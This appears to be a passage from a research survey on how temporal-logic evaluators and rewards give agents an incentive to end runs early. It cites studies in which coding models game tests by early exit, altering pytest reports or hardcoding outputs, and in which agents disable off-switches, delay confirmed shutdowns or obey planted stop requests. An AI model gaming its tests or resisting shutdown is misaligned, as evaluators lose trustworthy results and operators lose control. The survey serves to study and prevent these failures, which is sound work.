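"No test has failed" is a safety requirement, G ¬failed, and a run without tests satisfies it for the same reason that the robot in the stairwell satisfies G ¬zone. "Every test returned the right value" is a conjunction of reach requirements, F right₁ ∧ F right₂ ∧ …, with one for each test. The two differ only when the run stops short:

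| What happens in the test run | "No test has failed" | "Every test returned the right value" |
|---|---|---|
| All tests run, all outputs are right | pass | pass |
| All tests run, one output is wrong | fail | fail |
| The process ends with a success status before the first assertion | pass | fail |

### Four models and two evaluators

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) on hard problems from programming competitions. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained for 500 steps on 1,461 problems and held out another 163.

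Each program went through two evaluators. The lenient one runs the tests with pytest, a standard Python testing tool. Three known hacks get past it: ending the process early, which can prevent a failure from being recorded; returning an object that counts as equal to anything; and altering how pytest reports its results. The strict evaluator runs the program in a separate process, calls its main function on the same inputs, and compares the returned values with the expected ones. A program that exits early returns no valid value, which the strict evaluator counts as a failure.

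Only the lenient evaluator affected the reward. A correctly formatted answer earned 1 point, and passing the tests added 4. A model that can solve 5% of the problems would therefore average 1.2 points by trying to solve them and 5 points by exiting early every time.

In one setting, the system prompt described the three hacks. During training, the lenient pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Almost all the passing programs were hacks, mainly early exits. Hu and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt, which ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. The prohibitions delayed hacking and made it somewhat rarer, but didn't prevent it.

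In the other setting, the prompt didn't mention hacking, but the models had already trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents about the testing environment. These documents described ending a run early to avoid test failures as misaligned behaviour. The lenient rate again rose above the strict rate in all four models, and the three hacks accounted for most of the gap. Gemma and Llama came to favour early exit. The smaller Qwen model adopted it later and used it less often, and the larger one mostly altered the test reports. Both Qwen models passed the strict evaluator on some problems, but mainly by writing the expected outputs directly into their programs. The strict evaluator doesn't detect this shortcut, so its pass rate isn't a pure measure of problem-solving either.

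A program can pass the lenient evaluator and fail the strict one for reasons other than hacking, so Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if they also found one of the three mechanisms in its code. They inspected 200 early exits and 200 altered test reports by hand, and all 400 were hacks.

The documents seem to have been essential. When the researchers trained Gemma and the larger Qwen model by reinforcement learning without them, the models rarely passed even the lenient evaluator. The training method may explain this. It compares each attempt with the average of its group (32 attempts in the setting with documents). If one attempt exits early and the other 31 fail, the average is 1.125 points, so the early exit is 3.875 points above it and every other attempt is slightly below. Training therefore strongly reinforces even a rare early exit. But if all 32 attempts are honest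 failures, they score about the same, so the model can't learn that exiting early raises its score.

Other models also copied the trick without any reward. Hu and colleagues showed them Gemma's passing programs, most of them early exits, as examples of a teammate's work on other problems. With five examples, 28.0% of the programs Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote were confirmed hacks, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2% for GPT-5.5. When the examples came from the larger Qwen model and altered the test reports, the shares were 73.0% for Gemini, 73.6% for Claude and 0.2% for GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that early exits spread less readily because a bare exit looks unrelated to the task, while a file that changes the test reports looks like something a team might reuse.

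### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied whether a model that learns to hack its reward becomes misaligned in other ways. They needed an environment that reliably teaches hacking, so they took 103 coding problems and made the expected outputs in the tests wrong, which causes correct programs to fail. A model could pass by exiting before the assertions ran or by hardcoding, which means recognising the test inputs and returning the outputs that the tests expect. The system prompt described both hacks and gave an example of each.

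Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained for 24 steps, with five runs in the main condition. In the runs where the model learned to hack, the hack rate reached about 100% by the end. Once every attempt at a problem succeeds by hacking, all the attempts score the same and the model stops updating, so further training would not bring honest attempts back.

Jose and Stastny report a single rate for both hacks, so the share due to early exit is unknown. Either hack is enough to pass, so a rate of 100% is compatible with any mix of the two, including one with no early exits. Hu and colleagues' results don't reveal the share either, because their models chose among different hacks.

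The experiment shows that a model will learn to use a hack it has been shown when nothing else earns the reward. It doesn't show how often a model would learn early exit without hints, since these included a worked example. Because the tests were wrong, it also doesn't show how often a model would exit early when it could earn the reward by writing a correct program.

In a second condition, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Nearly every run then began hacking within 10 to 15 steps, faster and more reliably than without the documents.

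### Benchmarks that give credit for doing nothing

An agent can also end a run without doing anything, and some benchmarks count this as success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, including τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. But the benchmark checks only that the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes.

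These impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. A weak agent can score lower by attempting the tasks than by doing nothing. Suppose an agent handles half of the impossible airline requests correctly and so scores 19 percentage points. It then has to complete about 31% of the remaining airline tasks to match an agent that does nothing.

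Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. For tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", the language model that grades replies accepts an empty one. They estimate that flaws in WebArena's grading inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%, but they don't say how much of this comes from empty replies.

They used their checklist to repair a cybersecurity benchmark, CVE-Bench, but don't report repairing τ-bench or WebArena. Later that year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) still used 50 of the public airline tasks to compare 14 models. At least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, which scored 30%. If the share of impossible requests was unchanged, these models would have scored higher by doing nothing. Their low scores show that they hadn't adopted this strategy.

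*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) re-examined the airline tasks, partly by using two language models to look for mistakes in the tasks and answer keys. It gave the models only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, so this check can find tasks that fail a good agent but not tasks that pass an agent that does nothing.

### Temporal rules for tool calls

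Several research groups now use temporal logic to write rules for agents' tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts on other software. An early example, *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025), checks agents' recorded tool calls against LTL formulas. The effect of ending a session early depends on whether the rules concern earlier or later steps.

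*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses five rules, each requiring a matching approval before a risky action such as deleting data or transferring money. These rules refer only to earlier steps, so they can be checked when the action happens, and no obligation can be pending when the session closes. *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a checker for conversations with language models, whose safety rules also refer only to the past and so leave no obligations pending either. An agent can still satisfy all of these rules by doing nothing.

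*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also allows rules about later steps. In its system, ContrAgent, a contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee the agent must meet, both written in LTLf. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, written G(refund → F confirmation). After a refund, the contract is "active" until the confirmation goes out. ContrAgent can't block anything under this rule during that time, so up to this point it is as lenient as the weak view. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of every pending obligation. If the agent still doesn't send the confirmation, the verdict is "fail".

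If the agent must call a certain tool immediately after a trigger, ContrAgent rejects any other call, and an agent that ends the session instead violates the rule. These contracts therefore use the strong "next", which requires another step to follow.

The assumptions are less secure. A session satisfies a contract if its trace satisfies the implication from assumption to guarantee, and ContrAgent judges both on the finite trace. This allows the same escape as in the example of the vacuum cleaner and the cat. If the assumption is that the customer eventually replies, an agent can make it false by closing the session before the customer does. ContrAgent would then report an invalid environment and no violation by the agent. Xiao and colleagues' examples don't have this loophole because their assumption is "true". A designer who writes "eventually" into an assumption would have to watch for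 it.

Xiao and colleagues don't report how often agents close a session with an obligation pending, or how often the reminder works. One of their tests does show why a safety score should be reported with a success rate. On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, they measured safety as the share of forbidden tasks that the system blocked, and success as the share of permitted tasks that it completed. An agent that refused everything would score 100% on safety. A baseline in which a second language model approved or rejected each call scored 98% on safety but only 24% on success. ContrAgent also scored 98% on safety, with 90% success.

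*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) handles open obligations in much the same way. One example rule, G(search → F cite), requires a citation after every search. The system checks some rules before each tool call but leaves "eventually" rules until the run is over, when a search without a later citation counts as a violation. But the penalty is limited because the final score is the weighted share of rules the run satisfies. If ten rules have equal weight, an agent that quits with one obligation open loses a tenth of the score.

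An agent can satisfy another of their rules by refusing to answer. The rule requires every file name, identifier or number in the final answer to appear in some tool's output, and a refusal contains none of these. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where to find functions and classes in 16 Python repositories, and compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the models to answer from evidence or refuse. With the second prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Correct answers accounted for only 3.4 points of the increase, and refusals accounted for most of the rest.

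The same score was also used as a training reward, in one of the few experiments in which a language model learned from temporal rules. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a reward based half on rule compliance, a quarter on correctness of the answer and a quarter on similarity to a reference run. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, while correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. The untrained model had been cycling through its tools without making progress, so the drop in calls is not evidence of quitting. On the held-out problems, where the untrained model's runs had been about the right length, training hardly changed the number of calls. Quitting would have received little reward, because many of the rules require particular calls and the other two components favour a complete run. The experiment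 therefore doesn't show what the model would have done if the rules had contained only prohibitions.

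## Which treatments of the ending remove the incentive, and at what cost?

A designer who wants the warehouse robot to stay at work can change the requirement "always outside the zone" or change how the evaluator judges the end of the trace. The table compares six such changes with ordinary finite-trace semantics. Each number is the robot's expected reward, where the robot receives 1 at the end of the episode if its trace passes and 0 if it fails. In the last row, a robot that leaves early without a violation instead receives the probability that it would have stayed out of the zone for the rest of the shift.

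| Treatment | Stairwell at first move | Ten steps (one delivery), then stairwell | Works to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral semantics unchanged | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Crash labelled a violation | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Delivery required before the end | 0 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Minimum length of 50 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Last label repeated to step 50 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Strong view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
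| "Undecided" replaced by a correct value estimate | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If the last label is repeated, the robot's best choice is still the stairwell. Requiring a delivery postpones the exit by ten steps. Labelling the crash or setting a minimum length makes the full shift the best choice. Under the strong view and the value estimate, all three behaviours earn the same.

### Labelling the crash

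Once *stairwell* is on the list of facts, the designer can forbid it along with the zone. This doesn't affect a robot that stays on the floor, because it never breaks the new rule. But the rule covers only one exit, so if the robot can also end the episode by draining its battery or tipping over, it can earn 1 that way until the designer labels and forbids those exits too. The rule also doesn't deter a robot that has already entered the zone from taking the stairwell, since its trace fails anyway. About 64% of robots that work to the limit enter the zone.

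A learner that receives ordinary rewards needs a penalty as well as a label, and the penalty has to be large enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats every unsafe state as absorbing and charges the agent C at each step for ever after. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that heads for the crash then gets at most

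(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − γᴴC) / (1 − γ)

while an agent that stays safe gets at least r_min/(1 − γ). Staying safe is therefore better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For a robot that loses 1 at each step in the zone, with γ = 0.99 and a crash one step away, C must exceed 1.01 per step, or about 100 in total. The bound is high because it covers a robot that spends every step in the zone. In the warehouse, working has a value of only −2, so a single penalty of slightly more than 2 would be enough. In *ROSARL* (2023), the learner estimates the penalty during training, so the designer doesn't have to calculate it. With both methods, someone must still specify which states are unsafe.

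### Requiring a delivery or a minimum length

Requiring a delivery prevents the agent from satisfying the specification by exiting immediately, without the need for a list of crashes. The strict evaluator for coding agents works the same way because it requires a correct value from every test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) applies a similar principle to a set of small test environments. Its hidden performance score counts both the task and safety, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that finishes the task unsafely.

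The robot still leaves after its delivery. The formula must also specify the rest of its work to keep it there for a full shift, and specifying that work is hard when it is open-ended, such as keeping an aisle clear.

A minimum length of 50 steps blocks every early exit, including those nobody thought of, but it gives the robot a reason to idle. If the warehouse had a parking bay where the robot could stand without risk, fifty steps there would earn 1, the same as the stairwell earned before. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, cites a real case in which an agent learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. A minimum length also prolongs short jobs. A robot that finishes after ten steps must fill another forty, each carrying a 2% risk if there is no parking bay.

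The two conditions work better together. With a parking bay, the robot would deliver its parcel and then wait, passing with probability 0.82. It would remain intact, but would make only one delivery instead of working a full shift.

### Repeating the last label, and the strong view

Repeating the last label blocks the early exit in the door example but not the one through the stairwell, because the copied labels don't contain *zone* either. If the designer adds a special fact such as *crashed* to the copies and forbids it, this treatment becomes equivalent to labelling the crash and has the same gaps.

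The strong view removes the incentive to leave and every other incentive with it, since all policies fail G ¬zone. Eisner and colleagues define an operator that applies the strong view only where it is needed. Suppose *quit* is true whenever the robot ends its own run. The formula

φ trunc_s quit

requires φ to hold on the whole trace under the neutral view. It also requires that, wherever *quit* is true, the steps before it already satisfy φ under the strong view. No finite stretch does that for G ¬zone, so a robot that quits always fails, while a robot that works to the limit keeps its 0.36. For F delivered, the robot may quit once the parcel has arrived. The operator thus gives each requirement a sensible rule for voluntary exits, provided that something other than the robot sets *quit* reliably.

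### Estimating the steps not taken

If the robot leaves without violating G ¬zone, a monitor that allows for further steps returns the verdict "undecided". A designer can remove the incentive to leave early by replacing that verdict with the probability that the robot would have stayed out of the zone for the rest of the shift. At the first move this probability is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36. After ten safe steps it is 0.98⁴⁰, or 0.45, but only 82% of robots get that far, so the expected reward is still 0.36, as it is for leaving at any other step.

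The designer needs to estimate the probability of staying out of the zone from the robot's last position on the warehouse floor, as if it had gone on working. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models how people compare unfinished runs by adding the rewards so far to a value for the last state. If that last state is the bottom of the stairs, the correct probability of staying out of the zone is 1, and the robot again has an incentive to end the episode early.

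A correct estimate of the risk makes the robot indifferent between leaving and working, so any error in the estimate determines which it does. If the learner estimates the risk at 1% per step, leaving for the stairwell earns 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, and the robot leaves. If it estimates 3%, leaving earns 0.22 and the robot works. An overestimate tends to correct itself, because a working robot keeps collecting evidence about the floor. A robot that leaves at its first move collects none, so an underestimate is likely to last, and random exploration would correct it only slowly.

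A value estimate can also give a robot credit for work it didn't do. Under G ¬zone ∧ F delivered, a robot that leaves at once would again earn 0.36, because it would have delivered its parcel had it stayed. It makes more sense to estimate only the safety part, G ¬zone, and require the robot to actually deliver the parcel.

### When a human ends the run

The hardest objection to penalising early endings is that some are legitimate. Suppose an operator wants to switch the robot off for maintenance after ten steps without a violation, and the robot can disable the switch. If it disables the switch and works to the limit, it will stay out of the zone with probability 0.45.

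With a minimum length, accepting the stop earns 0, so the robot has an incentive to disable the switch. A delivery condition has the same effect if the operator comes before the parcel arrives. Under the unchanged semantics, accepting the stop earns 1, so the robot has an incentive to accept the stop and even to cause it. Only the correct value estimate gives 0.45 in both cases, so the robot has no incentive to interfere.

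Leike and colleagues make the same point about ordinary rewards. If shutdown means a return of zero, an agent gains by preventing it or by causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. In their off-switch environment, also set in a warehouse, the agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step. Half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends, so the agent earns most by taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Bacchiani's agents, trained on the task reward, usually pressed the button in a test with the same design.

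*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and criticises a more general version, proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Thorstad objects that an agent with some regard for human wishes would violate this assumption once a human had asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing might end badly. These are good objections to the theorem as a prediction of how advanced AI will behave, but they don't apply to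 a robot that learns only from the verdict on G ¬zone, because neither the formula nor the reward depends on what anyone asked.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, notes that patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that gives weight to distant rewards has more to lose from a stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function meets five standard criteria for accepting human correction in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, switching off leads to an absorbing state with zero reward, the agent can tamper with its own rewards, and some catastrophes earn positive reward. A reward function may still work in a particular warehouse.

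### Judging an ending by its cause

One option is to make the rule depend on who ended the run. The evaluator would judge the robot strictly if it ended the run by taking the stairwell, but would not penalize it if an operator stopped it. Orseau and Armstrong gave the best-known formal version of this idea in 2016.

In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The shutdowns halve the reward it can expect from carrying, and it learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong argue that the robot has mistaken the interruptions for part of the task. They therefore model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy:

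π′ = θ · I · π_int + (1 − θ · I) · π

Here π is the agent's normal policy, π_int is the behaviour an interruption imposes (such as standing still), I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

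Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning is, because its update target uses the value of the best next action even when a human forces a different one. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action that the agent actually takes. Forced actions therefore lower its estimates for the states where interruptions happen, and it learns to avoid those states. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy. Their proofs require endless exploration, so θ may approach 1 but not start there. They leave open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible in general. Leike and colleagues note that policy gradients, the family to which PPO belongs, are not safely interruptible without modification.

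Unlike forced actions, a permanent shutdown leaves no next state to learn from. To get a similar effect, the software has to treat the shutdown as a truncation and bootstrap from the state just before it. This uses the value estimate described earlier, but only for endings imposed from outside.

The designer uses an estimate because counting every operator's stop as a pass would recreate the stairwell exploit, with the operator in place of the stairs. The robot would earn 1 by getting the operator to stop it and 0.45 by continuing to work. Leaving interrupted runs out of the score is also risky. Leike and colleagues do this in their hidden performance measure, but warn that training an agent on it could introduce a bias.

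### When the cause is hard to establish

Language models offer a test of the cause-based rule, because the length limit on their answers is formally an outside ending, but the model can trigger it by writing more. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tried several ways of leaving cut-off answers out of the training update. Under one of them, the share of cut-off answers rose and overall training accuracy fell, while accuracy on finished answers kept rising. This is the expected result if a model learned to keep writing until the limit on problems it would otherwise get wrong. Longer reasoning on hard problems could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't prove that the model learned to do this.

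*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, excused a cut-off answer only if it met further conditions, such as not repeating itself. Training was more stable, and final performance higher, than when the researchers excused all cut-off answers or none. In the project described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), many good answers were long enough to reach the limit, so excusing all cut-off answers discarded most of the training data, and learning stalled. The remedy was to raise the limit.

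The robot could use the warehouse operator to end an episode, just as it used the length limit. Suppose it parks across a fire exit at step 5 and the operator switches it off at step 10. The log would record an operator's stop, although the robot provoked it. If the operator instead stops the robot whenever it is about to enter the zone, and those stops count as passes, a reckless robot gets a perfect record. A value estimate handles this second case better, because a robot at the edge of the zone has a probability of staying out that is close to zero. However, nobody can check the estimate against what would have happened without the stop.

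Researchers who study failures in systems of several AI agents also have to identify causes. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the cause of a failure as the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. By that standard, the robot at the fire exit would be responsible for its own shutdown. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) says the signs of such a step are often subtle and take people considerable effort to find. These studies concern wrong answers, but a cause-based rule for endings would require the same kind of judgement.

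An agent may also be unable to tell who wants it to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work. In one set of runs the agents had no means of checking where a request came from. The researchers also planted requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks, where the right response was to carry on. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the results were:

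| Model | Did not stop on a genuine request | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most models that reliably followed genuine requests were also easy to stop with a planted one. DeepSeek did fairly well on both counts, so the trade-off isn't absolute. The sample is small, with only 32 planted requests per model.

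Biyani and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that checked the operator's digital signature. Failures to stop on genuine requests fell from 23.0% to 0% for Fable 5 and from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen, but DeepSeek's rate rose slightly, to 8.5%. Some agents kept working even after the tool had confirmed the signature. Kimi delayed one confirmed shutdown, giving the reason that its finished work was still "unsubmitted". An agent under a delivery condition would have the same reason to delay. However, nobody trained these models on a temporal formula, and the reasons they gave may not have caused their behavior.

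A signature could also help the evaluator. If only the operator's controller can set the fact *switched off*, the robot can't end the episode itself and pass that off as the operator's decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that shutdown mechanisms run outside the agent's reasoning loop. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drones, draws on a formal model that separates the action an agent chose from the action carried out. A log of both would show whether the robot was heading for the stairs when the operator stopped it. But neither the signature nor the log would show that the robot had parked across the fire exit to provoke the stop.

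Strict rules against voluntary exits can also keep an agent from stopping when it should. Thorstad drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because stopping is right if going on would lead to catastrophe. A robot that notices its brakes failing should end its run, but a rule that counts every voluntary exit as a failure would teach it to keep driving. The designer can list such emergencies as exceptions, but then has to make sure the robot can't fake them.

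### Training for neutrality about length

Another approach avoids the question of cause by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, put an agent through a series of runs in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. It can't remember which lengths it chose before. The reward for a coin of value c is

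λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent chose the same length in earlier runs, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could have collected at the chosen length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short run in eight of its first ten attempts has its next reward multiplied by 0.73 if it chooses the short run again, and by 1.37 if it chooses the long one. The best policy is to pick each length equally often and collect as much as possible at that length.

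Dividing each result by m, the best possible result for a trace of that length, would remove the advantage of leaving by the stairwell. For G ¬zone, m is 1 on a trace that ends at the first move and 0.36 over a full shift, so leaving at once and working to the limit would both score 100%.

In grids they had not seen before, agents trained with this reward collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than agents trained on coins alone. A post on the same research, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a test in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Training roughly halved the average probability that they did so. For Qwen it fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped to 0.23 from a starting value of 0.42. These tests used small grids and written choices, which are very different from a robot's work.

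Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. An agent that is neutral about length will choose the short run half the time, however many coins the long one offers. A warehouse robot trained this way, if it could choose between the stairwell and a full shift, would take the stairwell in half of its runs. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that when no choice makes any length certain, such agents treat the odds of shutdown as fixed and do as well as they can at each length. But the stairwell makes one length certain, so the designer would still have to block it.
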